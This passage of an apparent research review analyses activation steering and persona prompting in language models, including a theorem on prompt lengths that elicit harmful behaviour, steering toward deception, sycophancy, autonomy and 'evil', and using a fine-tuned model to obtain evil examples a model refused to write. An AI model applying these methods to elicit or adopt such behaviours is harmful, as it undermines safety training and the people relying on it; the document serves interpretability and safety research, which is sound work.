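That correlation is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the probabilities rise from near 0 to near 1 as examples accumulate, and any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate strongly with them. Most of the strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths used in it. The more important limitation for the distance hypothesis is that the researchers fitted a separate slope for every behavior. The model therefore describes how a measured behavior responds, but doesn't predict the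 slope for a new one.

The corrigibility results from Panickssery and colleagues provide a small independent check on whether the effects of the system prompt and steering add in log odds. The baseline was 0.28, the system prompt added 1.04 and steering added 1.30. The sum is about 2.63, or a probability of 0.93, which matches what they measured with both methods together. This is only one case, and taking log odds of an average over many questions is approximate.

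Bigelow and colleagues also tested behaviors that models show more readily, such as an interest in science or music. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, but the model remained steerable and its response curves had a similar shape. This suggests that near and distant behaviors follow the same kind of curve from different starting points, though it doesn't establish that the curves are equally steep. Machiavellianism appears in the lists of both rare and more common behaviors, presumably by mistake.

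The model also implies that distance matters more with some methods than with others. Suppose g is 1 and r is 0.5. A behavior that starts at 1% has log odds of −4.60, so it takes about 4.60² = 21 examples to reach 50%. One that starts at 20% has log odds of −1.39 and takes about two. The rare behavior needs 11 times as many examples, although its log odds are only 3.3 times as far from zero. If steering adds 2 to the log odds of the rare behavior, about seven examples are enough.

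### Starting point and slope

Suppose a researcher wants a cruel king to appear in 80% of replies, which is a log odds of 1.39. If the king appears in 1% of replies without steering, the log odds have to rise by

1.39 − (−4.60) = 5.98

For a strict teacher who already appears in 20% of replies, the rise is 1.39 − (−1.39) = 2.77, compared with 5.98 for the king. Both rises are calculated from unrounded figures. If both characters have a slope of 1, the steering strength needed equals the rise, so the king needs 2.2 times as much force as the teacher.

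But if the king's slope is 3, the king needs a strength of only 1.99, which is less than the teacher needs. A rare character might have a steep slope if the model represents it very distinctly, so that a small push in its direction is unambiguous. Distance determines the starting point b, not the slope a. Distant behaviors therefore need more force on average if slopes are unrelated to distance, but not if distant behaviors have much steeper slopes.

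The slope also depends on the length of the steering vector. With a difference-of-means vector, a strength of 1 covers the whole gap between the two averages. If the king's two averages are further apart than the teacher's, the king's vector is longer and each unit of strength pushes the activations further. Comparing raw strengths could then hide the effect a researcher is looking for. Dividing by the typical length of the activations, as Raj does, makes the comparison fairer.

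Whatever the slope, the distribution of replies has to change by a minimum amount. Making the king appear in 80% of replies instead of 1% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.19 nats, while going from 20% to 80% requires at least 0.83. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) The change is smallest when the king's replies keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and so do all the other replies. By this measure, a distant behavior always requires a larger change than a near one with the same target. But KL divergence measures the change in the output, and a small push can sometimes cause a large change.

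Slopes do differ between behaviors. In Llama 3.1 8B, small amounts of steering affected narcissism less than they affected the other four behaviors, and narcissism took more examples to appear. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both the examples and the vector carried a weaker signal of narcissism. If so, narcissism took more force because the interventions expressed it less clearly, which is a separate factor from how rare it was at the start.

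### Rare behaviors and prompt length

Starting points and slopes also appear in a theorem about prompting. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) asked whether training can make harmful behavior so rare that no prompt will bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with weight w and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − w.

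The theorem requires w to be greater than zero. The ill-behaved source must also be recognizable. Given any number of sentences it has already written, its next sentence must on average favor it over the well-behaved source by more than β in log odds. Finally, on a scale from −1 for bad behavior to 1 for good, its average score must stay at or below some negative value γ whatever the prompt. Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

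n = (1/β) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

The prompt consists of sentences the ill-behaved source might have written. Each sentence adds about β to the log odds of that source, so the log odds start at a value set by the weight w and rise with the number of sentences at a slope of about β.

Because the weight w appears inside a logarithm, making a behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. A rarer behavior can therefore need fewer sentences if its β is larger. With ε at 0.1, a behavior with a weight of one in a thousand and a β of 1 takes 11 sentences, while one with a weight of one in a million and a β of 5 takes 4.

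Wolf and colleagues also found hints that post-training affects both numbers. In rough experiments with Llama 2 models, they estimated that β was about five times larger after post-training than before. They offer this as a conjecture because they had to use fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the ill-behaved source. If it is right, post-training moves a bad behavior further from the default but also makes the model respond more strongly to each sentence that suggests it.

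However, the theorem gives only a sufficient prompt length, so it cannot show that rare behaviors need long prompts. A cleverly chosen prompt might be much shorter. The theorem also depends on the mixture assumption, which may not describe a real model well.

### What happens as strength increases

The log-odds model puts no upper limit on steering strength, but Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering made the models choose between yes and no at random, even after many examples. This happened at different strengths for different behaviors.

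*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which every token belongs to one concept and every context contains only one concept. It also assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-of-means vector with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is how much higher the token's log probability is, on average, in contexts with the target concept than in the contrasting ones.

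A token becomes more likely as long as its M(z) is above the current average. But steering also raises that average, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely. Suppose a model steered toward cruelty can choose between "murderous", "rude" and "the", with M values of 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. At a strength of 2, the probabilities are 26%, 32% and 43%. At a strength of 5, they are 94%, 6% and less than 1%. The combined probability of the two cruel words rises steadily from 10% to almost 100%, but "rude" rises and then falls below its initial probability, so the strongly steered model is crueler but uses fewer different words.

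Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that steering always harms the model's general ability to predict text. They measure this by cross-entropy, the average surprisal of real text. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

½ × Var(M) × α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M(z) over the tokens the model would normally produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the harm. If the king needs 2.2 times the teacher's strength and the variances are equal, the king does more than four times as much damage. This would give distant behaviors worse side effects even if they were perfectly easy to produce.

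The researchers showed that in a real transformer, the type of network behind these language models, very strong steering makes the output depend only on the steering vector, regardless of the prompt. At a strength of 200, models steered toward medicine favored words such as "cardiovascular" and "patients".

Tests of the theory covered 11 models and 12 concepts. As predicted, the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, and cross-entropy formed a U-shape around zero steering strength. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases, however, the most likely token became a dash or a period, and the model produced neither the concept nor sensible text.

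*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage differently. It models both the preference for a behavior and the usefulness of the answer in log odds. Steering vectors are usually nearly perpendicular to the direction associated with usefulness, so they should not reduce it directly. Usefulness falls because a large push in any direction moves the activations outside the range the model can handle. Curves based on this idea typically fit the measured losses with an R² above 0.97. On this account, a distant behavior has worse side effects only if it needs a larger push.

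### Results that strain the model

If steering adds the same amount to every question's log odds, the questions' ranking by log odds should stay the same. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) tested steering on how models interpret words such as "some", which often implies "not all". Steering made such readings more common overall in all four models, but the correlations between the items' rankings before and after steering were weak and not statistically significant. Noise could also change the ranking, but the result suggests that a constant shift describes averages better than individual questions.

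Results were more varied in a larger model. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as it worked through 50 tasks with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user for help. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering toward autonomy at a strength of 2 raised its average number of other tool calls per task from 0.30 to 2.10. The average was 1.92 at a strength of 3, and at 5 the model stopped using tools.

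Yap reports a different pattern for eagerness to use tools. The share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58% at a strength of 2, then fell to 26% at 3. Yap interprets this as a sudden transition to a new way of behaving. However, the average number of calls other than questions to the user rose at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. The average is therefore compatible with a steadily increasing response, even though the share of tasks with any calls first fell.

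Steering toward persistence or risk-taking failed more clearly. The model asked the user for help less often, but no steering strength reliably increased its other actions. Poor detection of the trait doesn't seem to be the cause. Yap built each vector from a probe, a simple formula that predicts a trait from the model's activations. The probes for risk-taking and tool use came from the same layer and were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but only the tool-use vector produced more action. A direction can predict a behavior without controlling it, in which case the slope is close to zero and more force won't help.

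The size of the push did not predict the damage either. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, and the model still used tools in 74% of tasks. The deference vector at the same strength was 10.2 times the typical size, yet the model did not use tools in any task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that side effects depend only on how far a push takes the activations from their normal range. Yap tested one model on 50 tasks, which is too few to show how common such cases are.

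A character description in the prompt can also seem to cancel steering. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used the scores to find directions for the Big Five personality traits, including extraversion. They then gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that best described it. Steering switched its choices from one kind to the other. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength they tried.

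Frising and Balcells suggest that written instructions may take priority over steering. The log-odds model offers another explanation. If an extraverted choice starts at 50% probability, the description adds 8 to its log odds, and steering can add or subtract only 3, the probability stays above 99% however the model is steered. The two effects would still add up, but the effect of steering would be too small to see in the model's choices. The researchers could not steer more strongly, because the model produced gibberish at strengths beyond 0.4.

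An experimenter could decide between these explanations by using a description that only hints at extraversion and recording the probability of each statement instead of the final choice. If steering shifts the log odds by the usual amount, the strong description only hid the effect of steering. If the shift is smaller, the description has reduced the slope.

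## Activation steering compared across many traits

An experimenter who has measured how strongly one behavior responds to steering still doesn't know how strongly another will respond. Studies that steer dozens of behaviors in the same model can be used to check whether the response depends on distance from the default persona or whether something else predicts it better.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

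Zeng and colleagues took their 53 traits from four areas. Seventeen concern a clinician's manner, such as empathy or premature reassurance, and eight concern teaching young children, such as patience or playfulness. Nine concern agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence. The other 19 are general traits such as sarcasm and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 40 questions that might bring it out. In one of the questions for patience, a confused child asks whether 30 is bigger than 13.

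They steered two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and used gpt-oss-20b as the judge that scored answers from 0 to 100. A trait's label depends on its baseline expression and its gain, which is the change in its score at a steering strength of 2.5, averaged over several layers:

- A natural trait has a baseline of at least 70 and gains no more than 10 points.
- A steerable trait has a baseline below 70 and gains at least 10 points.
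- An intractable trait has a baseline below 70 and gains no more than 10 points, or the researchers cannot get the examples they need to make a vector.

| Area | Traits | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | Natural in gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |

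The figures for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model refused to write examples of it. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model did produce evil answers, so it may still be possible to steer a model toward an intractable trait.

The natural traits look like habits that developers train for. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory stance, meaning open-ended questions and tolerance of uncertainty, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

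Steering had its largest effects on traits the default persona lacks. In Qwen3-8B, the biggest gains were for hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to protocol (39), hallucination (39) and enmeshment, or adopting the user's perspective as one's own (37). Respectfulness, dependability and trustworthiness each changed by less than two points. In gpt-oss-20b, the biggest gains were for hyperbole, playfulness, excessive validation, sycophancy and a habit of confident interpretation, ranging from 30 to 46 points.

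Headroom accounts for part of this contrast. If hyperbole starts at 10 and respectfulness at 90, and the scores are treated as probabilities, hyperbole's 42-point gain raises its log odds by 2.28. The same increase in log odds would take respectfulness only from 90 to 98.9, so it would still count as natural. But respectfulness fell by 1.6 points. Unless the judge rarely gives scores above 90, the two traits did not respond equally even in log odds.

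Headroom only limits gains, so it also cannot explain why steering gpt-oss-20b toward humor lowered its humor score by 27 points. One possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues calculated gains only at the highest steering strength, where it may already have disrupted the answers. They did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have measured this disruption.

Disruption might also inflate some of the gains. A model pushed hard in any direction may start inventing facts, which the judge would score as hallucination. General disruption seems less likely to make a model follow a checklist more rigidly, so the vectors probably had specific effects.

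### How much the baseline predicts

Testing every combination of strength and layer took about 13 hours per trait on a single AI chip, so Zeng and colleagues proposed a faster screen that uses only the unsteered model. The screen labels a trait natural if its baseline is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. Its labels matched those from the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%).

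Much of this accuracy follows from the label definitions, which include the baseline. A trait that starts below 70 cannot be natural, and one that starts above 90 must be, because it cannot gain 10 points. The screen's predictions could be wrong only in two cases: when it predicts that a trait below 70 will gain at least 10 points, and when it predicts that a trait between 70 and 90 will not. For comparison, giving every trait the model's most common label would be correct for 53% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

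The labels also don't quite follow the definitions. In nine of the screen's ten errors, it predicted that a trait was steerable but the full test labeled it natural, which should be impossible for a trait with a baseline below 70. The screen needs only 20 to 40 questions per trait, so its baselines may have differed from those in the full test. That would not explain the tenth error, in which the full test labeled optimism in gpt-oss-20b steerable despite a baseline of 76.

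The screen may still save computing time, but it does not test the claim about force. A better test would use only the traits that start below 70 and find the smallest steering strength that raises each one to 70. If the claim is right, the traits with the lowest baselines should need the strongest steering.

### Fifty behaviors compared with prompting

Bas and Novak, whose paper is also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, sorted their 50 behaviors into five categories. For each vector, they wrote five prompts encouraging the behavior and five discouraging it, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They added the vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with those from telling the same model whom to play. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each behavior appeared.

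| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style rules, varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

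Bas and Novak explain this by saying that steering changes dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. But Llama clearly has some knowledge of Curie, since it can imitate her convincingly when prompted. The problem may be how researchers make the vector. Averaging over many questions keeps what Curie's answers have in common, such as a serious tone, but would mostly remove a fact about radium that appears in only a few.

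Distance might also explain these scores, since a pirate or a famous physicist is presumably further from the default persona than a somewhat more extraverted assistant. However, playing a doctor was also among the behaviors on which steering fell 40 to 60 points short of prompting, and a doctor's manner is not far from an assistant's. This favors the knowledge explanation. A direct test would compare Curie with an invented physicist who has the same manner but no real biography. If steering works much better for the invented physicist, then missing facts are what limit it for Curie.

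The category scores warrant some caution because Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting but not with the unsteered model. An ordinary assistant is already agreeable and conscientious, so the vectors may have contributed little to the 90.8 for personality traits. Their results also conflict, because when they varied the steering strength, stock characters and rules of style reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner.

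Steering also produced less coherent and less relevant text than prompting did. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44 with steering, compared with 79 for prompted Llama and 82 for a prompted version of GPT-4.

### When steering works backward

Researchers had known since 2024 that the same method can succeed with one behavior and fail with another. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested 40 sets of two-option questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, measuring steerability as the slope described earlier. Some behaviors hardly responded, and for several, steering pushed the answer in the wrong direction on almost half the questions.

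Part of the reason was unrelated to the behavior. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B. Even so, steering toward corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and steering toward self-awareness as a language model worked better when the target answer was A. A vector can therefore look weak because its effect depends on the layout of the question.

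Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behavior had only one dataset, so the correlation would be the same if steerability were a property of the behavior itself. Steerability can also depend on the model. Of the 19 general traits that Zeng and colleagues studied, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and only seven in gpt-oss-20b.

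One of Tan and colleagues' results comes close to a distance effect. They made steering vectors under one kind of prompt and tested them under another, such as one that told the model to avoid the behavior. The vectors transferred less well when the model's unsteered behavior differed more between the two prompts, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This worried them because people want to steer models toward things the models don't normally do. However, the correlations are weak, and they concern the distance between two prompts, not between a behavior and the default persona.

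### Agreement and separation

A steering vector is an average of activation differences, which can point in different directions. Suppose an experimenter subtracts the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted answer on two questions and gets (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector represents both differences poorly.

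Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, averaged these similarities for each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. They call the result directional agreement:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Here dᵢ is the difference for question i, and v is the steering vector. Behaviors with higher agreement responded more strongly to steering and had fewer questions on which it backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

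Their other predictor is how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. They projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻) / 2]

If the averages are 4 apart and both sets have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 8, d′ is 0.5 and they mostly overlap. Higher d′ predicted larger and more reliable steering effects.

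*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis on the same behaviors, compares vectors made from small samples with a reference vector made from 500 pairs of answers. For most behaviors, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. The more steerable behaviors needed fewer pairs to reach that similarity, so an experimenter could use the number of pairs needed to estimate a behavior's steerability before steering the model.

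These results could explain why a behavior far from the default can still have a steep slope. A model might almost never be impolite but represent impoliteness in much the same way on every question. However, Braun and colleagues did not compare agreement with baseline expression or any other measure of distance. They also tested only one older model, on two-option questions.

### Why studies disagree about separation

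Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviors (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756). They measured something different from Braun and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' findings appear to conflict.

Bas and Novak used the raw difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread. In the example with averages 4 apart, both behaviors would have the same raw difference, although one has eight times the d′ of the other. It is also unclear what the difference measures, because their paper describes it as a difference in activations in one passage and as a difference in the examples' trait scores in another. A difference in trait scores would contain no information about the model's activations.

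The studies also defined success differently. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering moved the model's preference from where it started. Bas and Novak used the trait score after steering, so a trait that starts at 90 and stays there counts as a success even if its vector has no effect. Using the final score could hide a real relationship between separation and the effect of steering.

Differences in spread can't be the whole explanation, because Braun's thesis found that even the raw differences tended to be larger for the more steerable behaviors. Steering strength may also contribute. A larger difference between the averages gives a longer steering vector, which shifts the activations further at the same multiplier. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, which mostly used a multiplier of 1, a larger shift would usually help. Bas and Novak used multipliers of up to 20, at which many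 traits had passed their peak and the text was becoming incoherent. Longer vectors could have helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones, leaving no overall correlation.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that vectors also contain some useful information about free-form answers. A regression on the persona vectors of 32 traits gave rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 when tested on one left-out trait at a time. To settle the disagreement, researchers could calculate d′ for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviors, scale every steering vector to the same length relative to the activations, and compare d′ with the gain in log odds over baseline.

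### How the vector is made

How strongly an experimenter has to steer depends on more than the behavior. Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction, some with worked examples and some with the answer attached. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But the seven kinds of vector worked about equally well on average, and a behavior that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

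The method used to calculate a direction can matter much more. Frising and Balcells compared several methods for extraversion. A regression that predicted the trait from average activations over the prompt gave steady control. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation without using the trait scores, gave vectors with no consistent effect at any strength. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes even the successful directions as better at detecting personality than at changing it.

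The amount of data used to build a vector also affects the strength at which it works best. For Bas and Novak's vegan character, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as strength increased. Adding examples reduced the raw difference between the two sets of examples but improved steering, presumably because noise averaged out.

This creates a problem for any comparison between near and distant behaviors. A model asked for examples of cruelty may write weak ones or refuse some of the questions. The resulting vector would be noisier than the one for politeness, so cruelty would seem to need stronger steering. Distance would then matter only because it made the examples worse, and an experimenter could remove the effect by taking the examples from a model more willing to write them. The successful transfer of the "evil" vector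 to gpt-oss-20b shows that this is sometimes possible.

### One preference vector under six personas

The studies so far steer a model from its default toward some trait. Another experiment first uses a prompt to move the model away from its default, then tests whether a vector made from the default persona still works.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B a choice between two tasks. They used its choices to score how much it preferred each of 6,000 tasks, which ranged from math problems to harmful requests. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. The probe's direction is the preference vector. None of the training prompts gave the model a character to play.

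The choice between two tasks was steered by adding the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. At the highest reported strength, the added vector was 6% as long as a typical activation. The default assistant chose the favored task about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

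The researchers repeated this with six personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character who enjoys suffering. On average, the same vector raised how often the favored task was chosen from about 5% to 95%. The increase was between 81 and 96 percentage points for every persona. Steering could even override a persona's wishes, making the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

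The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences had a correlation of −0.15. The simplest explanation is that the personas partly share a way of representing which task they prefer, even when they disagree about the tasks.

The vector's effect differed more between personas than is apparent from the percentages. Steering moved the choice from 1% to 99% for the default assistant, a change of 9.2 in log odds, and from 5.9% to 94.1% for the evil persona, a change of 5.5. The same steering therefore had roughly 60% as much effect on the evil persona. This estimate is rough because small errors near 0% or 100% make a large difference in log odds, and because the percentages are averages over many pairs of tasks.

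The claim about force would predict the weaker effect away from the default. But the evil persona, whose preferences least resembled the assistant's, was about as easy to steer as the average of the six. Leaving the default may have reduced the effect, with little further reduction for more distant personas. This resembles the strict reading of markedness, which has only two values. Alternatively, the vector may fit the assistant better because it was trained on the assistant's choices. Gilg and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by steering each persona with a vector trained on that persona's own choices.

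Headroom mattered again when steering was applied to only one of the two tasks. Pushing a harmless task upward had little effect on the default assistant, because it already liked most harmless tasks. The evil persona did not like most of them, and the same push raised its rate of choosing the steered task to more than 70%.

The vector also affected free-form answers, but its effect depended on the persona. It made the evil character more evil but left the default assistant at the bottom of the evilness scale. In one example, when asked what makes a meaningful life, the model at first refused to play the evil character but played it once steered. How much steering a character needs may thus depend partly on whether a prompt has already introduced it.

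It is uncertain how far these results extend. On the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted preferences very well, but steering changed choices by only about 6 percentage points, and steering up to 40 times as strongly did not help much. This test, which used only ten pairs of tasks, supports Yap's finding that a direction can predict behavior without controlling it. When the researchers fine-tuned this model to adopt a sadistic persona, the assistant's probe no longer predicted its preferences (correlation −0.10). Prompted personas may share more with the default than trained ones do, though probes did transfer to eleven characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B.

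### Distance and the force needed

None of these studies measured the minimum steering strength needed to bring each behavior to the same level, so none directly tests the claim that behaviors farther from the default persona need stronger steering. They do rule out a simple version of that claim, that any behavior the default persona never shows must be hard to produce.

Baseline expression may also exaggerate how far some of the most steerable traits are from the default persona. Several are assistant habits taken too far, such as sycophancy (too much agreeableness), excessive validation (too much empathy), and rigid adherence to protocol (too much order). A model that scores near zero on such a trait may need only a small shift in its activations to show it. Impoliteness, which had the second-largest gain in Qwen3-8B, is harder to explain this way because it is close to the opposite of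 what developers train for.

Directional agreement currently has better support than distance as a predictor of how a behavior will respond to steering. It measures a property of the steering vector itself, whereas two behaviors equally far from the default can have very different vectors. Distance could still matter through the starting point and the quality of the examples a model will produce.

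Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits would be a good set for separating these influences. Researchers could measure each trait's baseline, directional agreement and position on the Assistant Axis, then find the smallest push, relative to the length of the activations, that brings its score to 70. If position on the axis still predicted the size of the push among traits with similar baselines and agreement, the result would support the claim about force, because headroom and noisy vectors could not explain it.

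## Prompted characters near to and far from the default

Impoliteness was one of the easiest traits to add to Qwen3-8B by activation steering, but convincing villains have been much harder to get from a prompt. At first sight, this fits the claim about force. If prompts of the same kind apply roughly the same force, they should move a model a smaller fraction of the way to a distant character than to a near one.

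### Paragons, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from scenes in fiction. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels. Paragons are virtuous, like Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains set out to hurt people, like Joffrey Baratheon, a young king who threatens to behead whoever threw filth at him. The test set has 200 characters at each level, although villains make up only 2.6% of the full collection.

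The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor, named the character, and supplied a profile and the opening situation. Another language model then read the dialogue, listed everything that was out of character, and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer dialogues, which offer more chances for lapses. A character who speaks six times, with one lapse of severity 2 and another of severity 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

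The table shows the mean scores, followed by two checks on the result. One check compared the prompts "You are playing the role of [character]" and "You are [character]". The other used seven models that can answer with or without reasoning first.

| Moral level | All models | "Playing the role" | "You are" | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
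| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoist | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villain | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Fidelity falls at every step, but 0.43 of the total fall of 0.59 comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. This looks more like a threshold than a steady effect of distance. The levels might be unevenly spaced, and the character traits offer a rough way to check. Each character has about six traits, which Yi and colleagues classify as positive, neutral or negative. Negative traits make up less than 1% of traits for paragons, 7% for flawed-but-good characters, 43% for egoists and 68% for villains. If scores had kept falling at the same rate per negative trait, villains would have scored about 0.30 below egoists. The actual difference was 0.09, so making a selfish character malicious as well seems to reduce fidelity only slightly.

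A character's moral level is also a poor proxy for its distance from the default persona. The virtuous Valjean sounds no more like an AI assistant than the cruel Joffrey does. Lu and colleagues likewise found angels and demons about equally far from the assistant. A better test would compare a kind ghost with a selfish management consultant. If distance matters, the ghost should be harder to play.

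Reasoning first did not help, as it raised the villain score in three of the seven models and lowered it in the other four. This is some evidence against the idea that a model starts from its default persona and then corrects for the situation if it has time, because the extra time should have helped most with the characters least like an assistant.

### The traits that models play worst

Characters with negative traits lost more points on average (3.41) than those with neutral traits (3.23) or positive ones (3.16). Among villains, the negative traits with the largest losses were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Yi and colleagues attribute the larger losses to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful.

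Their figures for common traits make this less clear. Loyal characters had a higher average penalty than manipulative or cruel ones at every level where both occur, even though nobody trains a model to avoid loyalty. Among villains, the penalties were 3.74 for loyalty, 3.39 for manipulativeness and 3.33 for cruelty. There were only 23 loyal villains, but the 110 loyal paragons also had a high penalty, at 3.43. These averages seem to count a character's whole penalty toward each of its traits, so a loyal villain's penalty may be due to its other traits. The same problem affects the figures for deceit.

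One scene shows what goes wrong. Maeve, a queen and master manipulator, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the best of the tested models at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits and lost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve hurls insults and Erawan threatens to send her back in pieces, and lost 16 points.

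### Unexpected combinations

A character can also be hard to play because its traits rarely occur together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studied this in older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Its personas combined a group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The paper called a combination incongruous if, in Pew Research Center surveys, members of the group were less likely than others to hold the opinion. Each model wrote statements from the persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported.

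Models took the assigned side 9.7 percentage points more often for expected combinations than for unexpected ones. The gap was largest in politics (92.5% versus 75.9%), followed by race (89.1% versus 81.2%) and gender (82.8% versus 78.1%).

The study's design mostly prevents this result from counting as evidence for the distance hypothesis. Liu and colleagues paired every opinion with both groups, so support for higher military spending appears once with a liberal, where it is unexpected, and once with a conservative, where it is expected. Any difficulty that comes from the opinion's distance from the model's own default affects both averages, so the difference between them reflects the combination of opinion and group.

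The researchers also tested the model's default opinion by giving it the original survey questions. Models were easier to steer toward the side they had chosen by default only 51.5% of the time, and the default explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018). Many scores were already near 100%, which left little variation to explain. Even so, this is one of the few direct tests of whether a model's default predicts how well a prompt steers it.

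### Newer models

Later studies have mixed results on whether rare combinations of features are harder to simulate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models predict how groups of Americans answered Pew surveys. The personas had up to three features, such as party, race and religion. The error is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the prediction to be correct.

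Rarer combinations did not have higher errors overall once Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the estimated noise from small survey samples. Before this correction, rare combinations had the highest errors, such as 27.7% for Republican atheists. Few Republican atheists took the surveys, so their real average is uncertain. Noise accounted for an estimated 9.9 points of their error, and the remaining 17.8% was lower than the error for a typical combination. This analysis seems to cover only GPT-4o-mini.

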